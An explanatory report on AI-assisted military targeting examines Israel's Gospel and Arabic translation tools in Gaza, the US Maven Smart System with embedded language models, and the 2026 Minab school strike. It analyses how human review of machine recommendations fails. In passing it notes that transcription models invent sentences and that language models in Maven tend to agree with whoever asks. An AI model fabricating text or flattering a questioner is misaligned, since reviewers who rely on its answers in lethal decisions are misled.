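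## The Gospel and translation tools in Gaza: recommended buildings and machine-read messages

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is an Israeli program that recommends buildings and other sites, separate from Lavender, which rated people. The IDF first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. Israeli analysts also cross-check their targeting systems against phone calls and messages that other software has transcribed and translated from Arabic, so an error in transcription or translation can become evidence against a person or an address.

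### What comes with a recommendation

According to the IDF, the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects that are more likely to have a link to an armed group. An analyst then examines the basis of the suggestion, using its sources and any other relevant information, and decides whether the object is a military objective, meaning that its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action. The nomination then needs approval from an intelligence officer and a commander, as nominations that began with Lavender do.

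This description implies that the analyst can open the sources, though the IDF has not published what the screen shows. Noah Sylvia notes in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* that the Gospel reportedly gives no reasons for its selections. Both could be true, because software can list the records it used without showing which ones mattered. An analyst with the sources but no reasons could still discover that a building was misidentified, but it would take longer.

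+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, published in November 2023, gives the fullest account from officers and relies on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. They said the Gospel produces, among other things, automatic recommendations to bomb the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. Five sources said the target file for a home gives the number of civilians a strike may kill. When the general order was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file gave five or fewer. One official said that in earlier operations, a house with an estimate of five got approval only if a senior Hamas commander lived there.

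A file like this gives the reviewer more to question than Lavender's rating does. The reviewer can compare the address with a map, ask how the army knows who lives there, or refuse because too many civilians would die. But the estimate of civilian deaths depends on assumptions that the reviewer may not see. Officers who had worked on high-rise targets in earlier wars said they always assumed zero deaths, because the army would empty the building first. After 7 October, according to residents, the army destroyed some residential towers without warning. Nobody has shown that the file for any of those towers still contained an old estimate of zero, but if one did, a reviewer who saw only that number would have believed the building would be empty.

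A building's link to Hamas can also be real but of little use to a reviewer. The IDF classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. The air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target. Former officers did not dispute that each file contained some link to Hamas. One said that Hamas was everywhere in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to target a high-rise could find a reason. If nearly every tower has such a link, confirming it does not help a reviewer distinguish a headquarters from a block of flats with one rented office. The reviewer needs to know what the linked space is used for now, and whether that use is important enough to justify destroying the building.

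A person may also be away from the address recorded for them in a database. A soldier who had worked with the targeting systems told the Associated Press that AI might flag a house whose owner has links to Hamas but lives elsewhere, so people must confirm who is inside before a strike. On 10 October 2023 an Israeli strike killed 40 people in an apartment block in Gaza's Sheikh Radwan district. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived there but was out, +972 Magazine reported. A reviewer who checked only his link to the address would have found it correct. Nobody has said whether the Gospel recommended that block.

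### Who produces the target

The IDF now says that its tools do not "select or generate targets on their own". In November 2023 its spokesperson described the Gospel as a way to use "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that the machine turned data into "targets for attack".

The change may be partly in vocabulary. If a "target" means a nomination that someone must still review, the software can produce targets without deciding what the army bombs. The dispute is then about what the reviewers do. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a human eye went over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Someone who had worked in the army's targets division said that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had no time to examine them deeply, and felt that superiors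 judged them by how many they produced. With a checklist, staff can confirm that a file has an address, a link and a civilian estimate, but not that the link is real.

Sylvia at first doubted that the software produced finished targets. It would have to read many kinds of data, weigh the reliability of each item, combine them with existing records and perhaps estimate civilian deaths, which he thought far beyond any comparable military system. He thought it more likely that the software flagged places worth attention and that people built the targets. In his later RUSI commentary, he wrote that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions and that the number of strikes supported the claim that people were not thoroughly analysing each target. But he called the reported facts contentious and said that nobody could fully test them unless the IDF opened its systems.

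The IDF has also said it aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's, according to Sylvia's first article. In the IDF's own description, the analyst starts from the software's suggestion, so a match doesn't show whether the analyst confirmed the suggestion or only accepted it. A match would be a strong safeguard if the analyst studied the building without knowing the software's answer. Sylvia pointed out that the IDF does not explain what happens when the two disagree. It would help to know how often and why analysts reject the Gospel's suggestions, but the IDF has not published this.

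### A hundred targets a day

The best-known figure for the Gospel's output comes from Kochavi, who said that it generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. Van der Hoeven's *AI picks targets in Gaza war* quotes a version in which Kochavi adds that the army attacked half of the machine's targets.

Kochavi's figure is from an 11-day war in 2021 and cannot by itself explain the bombing of 2023. The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, about 430 a day. At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, the machine would have supplied only 3,500. Either its output had grown, or most of the targets came from other sources, such as files prepared before the war, Lavender's names, or troops and aircraft that spotted fighters.

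Tal Mimran, a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military for ten years, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to spend a day or more reviewing and approving one strike. At that rate, 100 targets a day would require 2,000 people, but Kochavi said the targets division had hundreds. The table uses the 300 soldiers Dwoskin reported at the target centre early in the war and assumes that each worked eight hours a day on nothing else.

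| Targets a day | Working hours available for each |
|---|---|
| 100 (Kochavi, 2021) | 24 |
| 430 (targets attacked, late 2023) | 5.6 |
| For comparison: 20 people for one day | 160 |

These averages are far above a few minutes, so the pace alone does not show that anyone skipped the evidence. They are also overestimates, since many of the 300 must have had other duties. The officers' testimony about checklists and quotas is stronger evidence of hurried review.

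A senior official told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that the army could generate targets faster than it attacked them. In 2014 and 2021, the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within weeks. A surplus should make reviewers stricter, because the army can reject a doubtful building and still have enough to bomb. But it makes them more lenient if superiors count the targets each team produces, since every refusal lowers the team's count.

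### From a phone call to searchable text

The Associated Press published its investigation of the translation tools in February 2025. Its reporters reviewed Microsoft's internal data and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli military, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of American technology companies. In March 2024, the military used Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence nearly 200 times as much as it had just before the Hamas attack, and it made heavy use of transcription and translation.

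According to an intelligence officer who works with the systems, the military collects calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance and uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate them. Officers then search the text for terms and patterns. For instance, they can find passages in which people give each other directions and compare those with the military's own AI systems to pinpoint a location.

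Without translation tools, the military could read only a fraction of what it collects. They also let an officer who knows no Arabic read a whole conversation, including the parts that make a suspect look innocent, rather than only what a linguist chose to write down.

An intercepted call appears on a person's profile with its time and the names and numbers of those on the line. Hearing the audio, or even seeing a translated transcript, takes an extra step, according to the Associated Press. An analyst who skips that step sees much the same kind of phone metadata that SKYNET used.

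The text itself can be wrong. Speech and translation models usually work best in English. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can invent sentences that nobody spoke, some of them violent. The Microsoft data did not show which OpenAI models the Israeli military used, so it is not evidence that Whisper handled intercepts from Gaza. Two former senior military leaders told Dwoskin, whose article the NZ Herald carried, that an internal audit had found errors in some Arabic-language tools, which failed to recognise key slang. The IDF has also described using AI to analyse the emotional tone of messages, a technique that can miss slang and jargon, so a boast or an angry joke could look like a threat.

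### A word for "payment" and a list of pupils

One intelligence officer gave the Associated Press two worked examples. He is the only published source for both.

The Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube also means "payment". The software chose the wrong meaning, and the person who checked the translation did not notice at first. The officer, who was there by chance, caught the error. He said that people talking about payments could otherwise have ended up on target lists.

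The Associated Press does not say whether he listened to the call or read the Arabic, but he needed more than the isolated word. The same word has both meanings, so even a perfect transcript would contain it, and only the rest of the conversation shows whether the speakers are discussing a debt or a weapon. A reviewer who saw only the Hebrew would have read a normal sentence about a grenade launcher.

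The software can also repeat such an error across many calls. Suppose that 10,000 intercepted calls mention payments, 50 mention launcher grips, and the software confuses the two in 1% of the calls about payments. A search for launcher grips returns 100 calls about money and 50 about weapons, so two-thirds of the results are wrong. If an Arabic speaker reads all 150 and removes 90% of the mistakes, 10 of the remaining 60 calls, or 17%, are still wrong. These numbers are invented, but people mention money far more often than grenade launchers, so the problem is the same one SKYNET had with rare couriers.

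The other example was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which the system had attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list of at least 1,000 high school students in one area of Gaza, whom the system had identified as potential militants. The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating item in the files, and that the students could have been wrongly flagged if he had not caught the mistake.

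The translation may not have been at fault here. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet and could read its title, even in translation, had a good chance of seeing the error. But a reviewer who saw only that a profile had one incriminating document would have had no reason to suspect that it was about school exams. The Associated Press does not report why the system treated the list as suspicious.

An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025) misreports the officer's account of the pupils. It lists them among people the military wrongfully targeted because of errors, and a reader of the summary alone could not know that the officer had described a mistake he caught.

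Nobody has publicly traced a death to a particular mistranslation. The same officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations, but the Associated Press does not say whether any of them led to a strike. Its sources said it is very hard to isolate AI's part in an error because officers combine AI with so much other intelligence. In November 2023, for example, an Israeli strike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother. An intelligence officer suggested that AI had probably pinpointed a house, that other intelligence had placed a person there, and that the car had then left. He said the mistake could have happened at any point. The military denied using AI systems during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

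### Why a reviewer needs Arabic as well as access

The table sets out what a reviewer would need in order to notice each kind of mistake.

| Mistake | What reveals it | Can a reviewer without Arabic notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The software mishears or invents a sentence | The audio | No |
| It picks the wrong meaning of a word | The Arabic, with the rest of the conversation | Only if the Hebrew stops making sense |
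| It misses slang or a joke | The audio and knowledge of the dialect | Rarely |
| It attaches an irrelevant document | The document itself | Yes, if the reviewer opens it and the title is translated correctly |

A fluent mistranslation gives the reader no sign that it is wrong. A second program that works from the same faulty transcript will repeat the mistake, just as the copied databases repeated an error before the Belgrade bombing. A reviewer who doesn't know Arabic can compare the message with other evidence, such as the speaker's job, but cannot determine what the speaker said.

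The IDF told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, and any intelligence used to identify a target. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), the shorter version of the story, quotes the military as saying only that a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. The wording matters because someone checking a Hebrew sentence against an Arabic transcript would need the recording to find words that the software had misheard.

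In the "payment" case, staff followed the rule and checked the translation, but the check still failed. The officer also worried that teenage colleagues, under pressure to find targets quickly, would jump to conclusions. Mimran said some people might be lazy, while others might be afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong.

Proper checking would not need an enormous staff, because reviewers would only have to hear the few calls that persuaded an analyst, not everything the army has recorded. If each nomination relied on ten three-minute calls, an Arabic speaker would need half an hour to hear them. Checking 100 nominations a day would then take 50 hours, the work of about six people, and checking 430 would take 215 hours, or 27 people. The real burden depends on how many calls support each target and how many Arabic speakers the army can spare, neither of which is public.

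### Asking a model about a person

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, revealed in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was training its own large language model. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text how to generate, translate and summarise it. According to one source, the unit had used 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians. An officer who led the project explained in a public lecture that existing models handled the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the spoken dialects in the intercepts.

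The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether anyone had used it operationally. Nothing published links it to a strike. Ori Goshen, whose company, AI21 Labs, had employees working on the project as reservists, said such a model could let officers ask whether two people had ever met, but conceded that the answers often make no sense.

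An officer can check a "yes" if the model identifies the call in which the two men arranged to meet. A "no" is harder to check because there is no recording to open. The model may have missed the call, misread a nickname or never had the right recording. If the question is whether anything in a man's messages suggests that he is a civilian, a mistaken "no" hides a reason to reject him as a target, and the reviewer has no sign that anything was missed.

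Unit 8200 already uses smaller models to transcribe and translate spoken Arabic. The investigation's clearest evidence about their effects comes from the West Bank, where commanders can read intercepts in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres, and choose people to arrest. One source said that a division commander might want 100 arrests a month. The practice does not contradict the IDF's rule on targets because these were arrests, not air strikes. The IDF answered only that professionals lead a rigorous process whenever it uses such tools.

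## Maven Smart System: what American reviewers see on the screen

More is public about what users see in Maven Smart System, the Gospel's nearest American counterpart, because the Pentagon and Palantir, the data-analysis company that builds it, have demonstrated it to audiences. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepts and other records on one map, where a user who sees a vehicle can also assign a weapon to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 data inputs. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the programme in 2026, counted 179 at US Central Command in 2024, and industry sources say the number has grown since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

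Much about Maven is still secret. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, notes that the Pentagon has exempted the programme from freedom-of-information requests for years. The best public evidence comes from people with a commercial interest in the system, from officers who like it, and from Manson's interviews, which include critics.

### From a white dot to a map

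Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones filmed more than analysts could watch. Its founder, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted software to pick out objects in the video. In the first demonstration, the software put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

The first users, special operations troops in Somalia, soon disconnected the software. It assessed each still frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and it marked everything, as Manson explained to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The developers also had to choose between an outlined box and a solid blob, which could hide a weapon or anything else on a person's shoulder. In Uruzgan, the drone crew had spent hours looking for rifles, and a blob would have covered the area they needed to see.

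The troops came back to the software after a Maven contractor helped them adjust it. During one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a much better figure, about 80% accuracy after a week of trials in the Middle East. Both may be right if the 80% is the share of real objects that the software named correctly and Manson's figure of more than half is the share of its marks that were mistaken. Software that marks too many things can find most of the real objects and still produce many false detections.

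Even after the software could detect cars and people, staff still passed the results around on whiteboards, slides, paper and email, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley says in Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir*. Google, an early partner, did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, and Cukor turned to Palantir for a map that would hold everything. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the map for targeting in 2020. From 2022, the corps used it to find Russian targets for Ukraine, and it passed on 267 targets on its busiest day.

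The Ukrainians received a package that often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans called it a "point of interest" to avoid the word "target". From this alone, a Ukrainian officer could tell how recent the information was, but he would have had to look for himself to learn what was there.

Cukor also wanted to "go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations", in Manson's words. Under the Joint Chiefs' written procedure, several intelligence agencies may vote on a target before a commander approves it. An operator who selects a moving vehicle on a map may be the first person to judge what it is.

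### From a detection to a strike

Official demonstrations, Palantir's documents and one unit's account describe roughly the same sequence:

1. The user chooses which kinds of data the map shows. Stanley said in a demonstration that people could "select-deselect different types of data", as Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes him.
2. Software looks for objects in live drone video or satellite images. It labels possible targets and draws a yellow box around them. The user can confirm or correct the label.
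3. The user turns a detection into a nomination. Stanley described this as "left click, right click, left click".
4. The nomination joins others on a board with a column for each stage, from identification to the check of damage afterwards. It moves along as people approve it.
5. Software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
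6. The user orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds.

Palantir's brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) shows the board in step 4 but does not mention Maven. Kris Yotam's wiki has a copy of Wikipedia's *Project Maven* article, which lists a target workbench among Maven's components, so the two workbenches are probably the same product or closely related. The military's version may differ from the brochure's.

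Lyddane (2024), in *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence*, describes a five-person team at an air base in Qatar. The software filtered the data by settings that users had chosen and passed what remained to an intelligence analyst. Operations staff then validated the analyst's findings against the commander's objective, and the result could go straight to the artillery's computers. Lyddane places positive identification at the start of the process but does not describe a separate check by another agency. His brigade was using the system and praising it in a press release, so he had little reason to dwell on mistakes.

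### What a reviewer can open

Maven draws boxes on live video, so the user sees the underlying intelligence along with the label. Someone who doubts the label "launcher" can look at the vehicle and switch to another sensor's view without leaving the program, according to CSIS. That is far more than a reviewer got from Lavender's rating. The video helps with objects that can be recognized by sight, such as tanks and ships.

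The evidence shown for a target on the board depends on what people have attached to it. Palantir's brochure says that users can attach detections, photographs and documents, but it doesn't say that the software holds back a nomination without them. Administrators can set the approvals that a sensitive target needs, and the software can compare the target's location with a no-strike list.

The brochure also advertises warnings about "the decay time of intelligence". This may explain why some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, an expectation that the officials who investigated the Minab strike could not explain, according to the Los Angeles Times. Palantir told the newspaper that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. The brochure's claim and Palantir's statement could both be true, because a program can only calculate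 age from the date it has, and the main American targeting database dates a remark by its last edit.

A senior officer and an analyst who open the same target in Maven can't assume that they see the same information. In Palantir's example, an imagery analyst sees only the columns for targets under investigation or sent for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, confirms that Maven adapts the display to each person's role and clearance.

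| On the screen | What the reviewer can check there | What someone decided earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow box on an image | Whether the object looks like its label | Which cameras feed the system, and what the software learned to recognise |
| Point on the map | Whether other sensors show the same thing | Which kinds of data are switched on |
| Nominated target | Attached files, warnings, nearby protected sites | What the nominator attached |
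| Ranked weapons | Distance, fuel and time | How the program ranks them |
| A language model's answer | The documents, if the answer names them | Which documents the model received |

CSIS describes a label on each detection but no confidence score, so it is unclear whether users see how sure the software is. The public descriptions also do not make clear whether the person who gives final approval can open an intercept or an informant's report, or can see only a line that refers to it. The activity log in the brochure records changes to a target, such as a move from one column to the next. That would show who approved a target and when, but not whether they had opened the photograph. Probasco deliberately left out such details because the military still uses the system.

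### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence of Maven's speed comes from Probasco's study. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

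This compares an exercise with a war. The count of 20 also leaves out people the cell depended on, such as the Palantir engineers who worked beside the soldiers. Probasco wanted to explain how the Army got the software built. Her comparison measures efficiency, and she gives no error rate for either cell.

Cukor said that before such software, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a target took ten hours of work, the analysis would have taken 18 minutes. Software that removed all the gathering would let an analyst finish in those 18 minutes, about 33 times as fast, and still study the evidence for as long as before. Any greater gain must come from the analysis, with either the software doing part of it or people doing less of it.

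The limit of 33 is only approximate, because Cukor's percentages were an offhand estimate and the Iraq cell's staff had other duties. It still shows the problem with CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", which is plausible for a large gain in speed but doubtful when one person does the work of a hundred.

Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, which in Probasco's account includes decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision if only one person looked at each case. Probasco described the rate as a goal, but Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* later presented 1,000 nominations an hour as something the system can already do.

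Newer figures are more impressive and harder to interpret:

- In 2024, the corps could pass on a target in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET. The same step had taken 12 hours in 2020, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*.
- In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that one targeting cell had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported.
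- Before the attack on Iran in February 2026, Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, officials told the Los Angeles Times.
- Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war and about 6,000 in the first ten days, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). That is an average of 600 a day, so 5,000 cannot be a count of strikes. It probably measures how many candidates the system can handle, and nobody has said how many of those a person examines. CSIS credits Maven with helping to make the first day's total ten times what had been possible before. Manson is more careful and told Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because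 of AI". Planners with enough aircraft, missiles and prepared files could also strike many targets in a day without it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI turned some processes that took hours or days into seconds, but that people would always make the final decisions. The statement does not cover how long people had to make them. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Probasco's study, quotes him approvingly.

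### How often the software is right

The only widely quoted comparison between Maven and human analysts is from 2024. Bloomberg reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and people 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer rate.

Software that is worse than people at reviewing images can still be useful, because people can't look at them all. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

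Suppose satellites photograph 1,000 missile launchers, and the two percentages are the shares of launchers that the analysts and the software would each recognise. Working alone, the analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, so they see 100 launchers and recognise 84. If the software searches every image, it marks 600 launchers, and analysts who check only the marks confirm 504. They find six times as many launchers this way, despite the software's lower score. But the other 400 launchers never reach an analyst, and neither does anything else the software missed, such as an unmarked child beside a launcher.

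The example does not cover false marks, which matter more to the people on the ground. An analyst can remove them, since the image is visible. Manson quotes an officer describing how quickly he agreed with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If he accepted everything, the result would be exactly as accurate as the software alone. He may still have checked each one, because an experienced soldier may need only a second or two to recognise a tank, but his remark shows how little effort it takes to agree.

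The early software also had not been trained for Ukraine's snow or tanks, so the Americans had to collect new images and retrain it overnight. Probasco met soldiers who noticed the software getting worse when the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched off programs whose accuracy had fallen. This is good evidence that some reviewers check the software's output, and that they could tell when it was wrong because they saw the images as well as the labels. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

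One member of the Maven team has argued that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had not delayed putting AI on its drone video, and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay. His argument is reasonable for the child who was visible two minutes before the launch, because an expectation of finding only a bomber would not have influenced the software's detections. But the software could not have corrected the main mistake, which was taking Zemari Ahmadi for a bomber, because "white car" and "man carrying container" would have been accurate labels for his car and for him carrying water.

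### Language models inside Maven

Since about 2024, Palantir has added large language models to Maven. Manson told Bateman that the models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told Manson that the models could find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, and suggest how to respond.

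CSIS read unpublished Palantir documents that describe the tools in more detail. One tool, Maven Threads, lets users upload documents and work through them with a model. Another lets a unit set up assistants that draw on its own information. A third helps staff decide what they may share with allies, a process that is usually slow. This tool could get more intelligence to allied reviewers, though only what the rules allow them to see.

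A yellow box leaves the reviewer looking at the picture, but a model's answer replaces a stack of documents with a paragraph. Pentagon users went through 20 billion tokens, or fragments of words, a day during the Iran campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Spread over the 80,000 or so users that CSIS estimates for Maven, this would be 250,000 tokens each a day, or about 190,000 words, which would take a person about 12 hours to read. Much of the text may have had nothing to do with targets, and some users surely consumed far more than others, but the models were evidently processing text that nobody had time to read.

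Manson also points out that such models tend to agree with the person asking, so it is better for an officer to ask what a compound is than whether it is a naval base. She describes one safeguard in which the model checks its answer before showing it. This may catch a misread sentence but not an outdated document, because the model uses the same documents both times.

An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Manson's figures of 1,000 and 5,000 targets a day also differ by a factor of five and may come from the same source, so they hardly count as separate confirmation.

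The model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, and Palantir announced its partnership with the company in November 2024. News reports say that the military used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. Claude apparently played no decisive part in the choice of the Minab school as a target, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

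In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from what they supply, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results by the spring.

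SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. When CSIS published its account, it was unclear which of their models, if any, would run inside Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the military had depended on one supplier and could not simply switch to another. The disputed clauses governed what the military could use a model for, but not whether its answers must name their sources, which matters more to a reviewer than which company supplies the model.

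### Closer evidence and earlier choices

Supporters say that Maven brings evidence to people who used to do without it. Before Maven, according to Probasco, Army units that coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images, and analysts carried printouts between terminals. Reviewers are much better off by that standard. Examining evidence requires a connection, time and clearance, and Maven greatly improves the connection.

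The opposing argument is that a map with 179 inputs looks complete, so a reviewer is less likely to ask what is missing. Marta Bo, a researcher on the law of war, makes part of this case in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She writes that planners choose which datasets the system uses to recommend targets, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how it reached a recommendation. Because the platforms can flag old data and prompt users to consult newer images, she blames the people who configure and use them as well as the technology. Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding, even though a commander still makes the final decision.

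Both arguments apply, but to different targets. A tank in a field is a strong case for Maven because the reviewer can see that it is a tank. A building is harder to judge, because the satellite image may show little more than a roof and the reviewer usually learns the building's purpose from a record. Campaigns that open with strikes on fixed sites, as the one against Iran did, depend heavily on such records.

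Connecting the system to more sources would help, but it would also make the remaining gaps harder to notice. Reviewers who worked from printouts knew they had seen only what someone had brought them. Palantir's brochure describes how to attach evidence to a target, but it mentions no place to list the sources that nobody consulted or that the system could not reach.

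## The Minab school, 2026: an outdated database entry that became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. When the building became a target, the American record of it was about ten years out of date and still listed it as part of the base.

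The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. But Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

Almost everything public about the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg or CNN. The Los Angeles Times republished both of Bloomberg's investigations, so its two articles come from Bloomberg's newsroom. Some of Bloomberg's sources were directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, whose report is still secret.

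### Counting the dead

Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced 156 deaths: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars matched nearly all of the names on his list with independent sources.

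Earlier death tolls were higher. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. State media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, a total of 182. The prosecutor later referred to 168 as the earlier total for everyone, so 182 may count the adults twice. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

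The school was already sending pupils home because the war had begun, but many parents said they had 30 minutes' notice or less. After the first missile hit, a teacher and the principal led a group of children to the prayer room. A Red Crescent doctor said the second missile hit that part of the building. Just Security reports three missiles, while the Los Angeles Times reports two.

### What the satellite images showed

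Overhead images show the building's change of use. CNN's July investigation, retold in Romanian in Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, described images from 2013, 2016 and 2025. Bloomberg described images from 2017 and 2018.

- **2013:** The school building and the naval base share one compound.
- **2016:** A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance.
- **2017:** The walls and entrances that separate the two sites appear to be complete.
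- **2018:** Bright paint covers the walls, and the yard has a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings.
- **December 2025:** Dozens of people appear to be playing in the yard.

The school also had a website, and Reuters (2026) found archived copies that placed the school next to an IRGC compound. Image analysts could have seen a playground in Minab, and an internet search would have given them the school's name, whereas the office block that analysts looked at in Belgrade had no flag or sign on it.

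In 2019, at least one American analyst studying possible future targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed and entered a remark in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark to commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

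These are probably two descriptions of the same event. A remark about a new wall and entrance would have given a later reader a reason to look at the building again, while a remark that it was now a school would have given grounds to reject it as a target. The exact wording of the remark is not public.

Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the targeting database. The published accounts do not explain why. The later analysts may have missed the changes, or they may have seen the 2019 remark and assumed that its author had already reported them. They had access to the evidence and, with no war under way, presumably had time to study it. But they lacked a working route from the tool where they wrote their remarks to the record that targeting officers would read.

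Targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, according to the New York Times. That would date it to early 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play markings were already there. If that date is right, a closer look at the imagery they had might have been enough to make them doubt the record.

CNN's sources said that the intelligence on the site was more than ten years old, which would mean it predated the fence. The two ages are compatible if someone had added a newer image to the file without updating the description. An officer who opened such a file would have read "naval facility" and then seen a picture of some buildings beside a naval base. According to Newser's summary of a Semafor report, former military officials and others familiar with the operation said that analysts failed to spot "subtle but important changes" in the images. A football pitch is easy to see, but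 it doesn't distinguish a school from a military base, which can have one too.

### MIDB and its delayed successor

The official database was the MIDB, which people often have to update by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". Under the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, it is still the authoritative source on foreign installations and the national database for target lists and no-strike lists.

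Because both lists are kept in one place, a single wrong entry can affect both. A school recorded in MIDB as a naval facility will presumably be missing from the no-strike list, so a search of that list will find no conflict. The no-strike search before the Belgrade bombing failed in much the same way.

The military has long known that its records go out of date in places where it is not fighting. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some of its targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, when war with North Korea seemed possible, the intelligence agencies set out to update outdated records on several thousand targets there. They ordered new satellite images and gathered other kinds of intelligence, and the work took more than a year.

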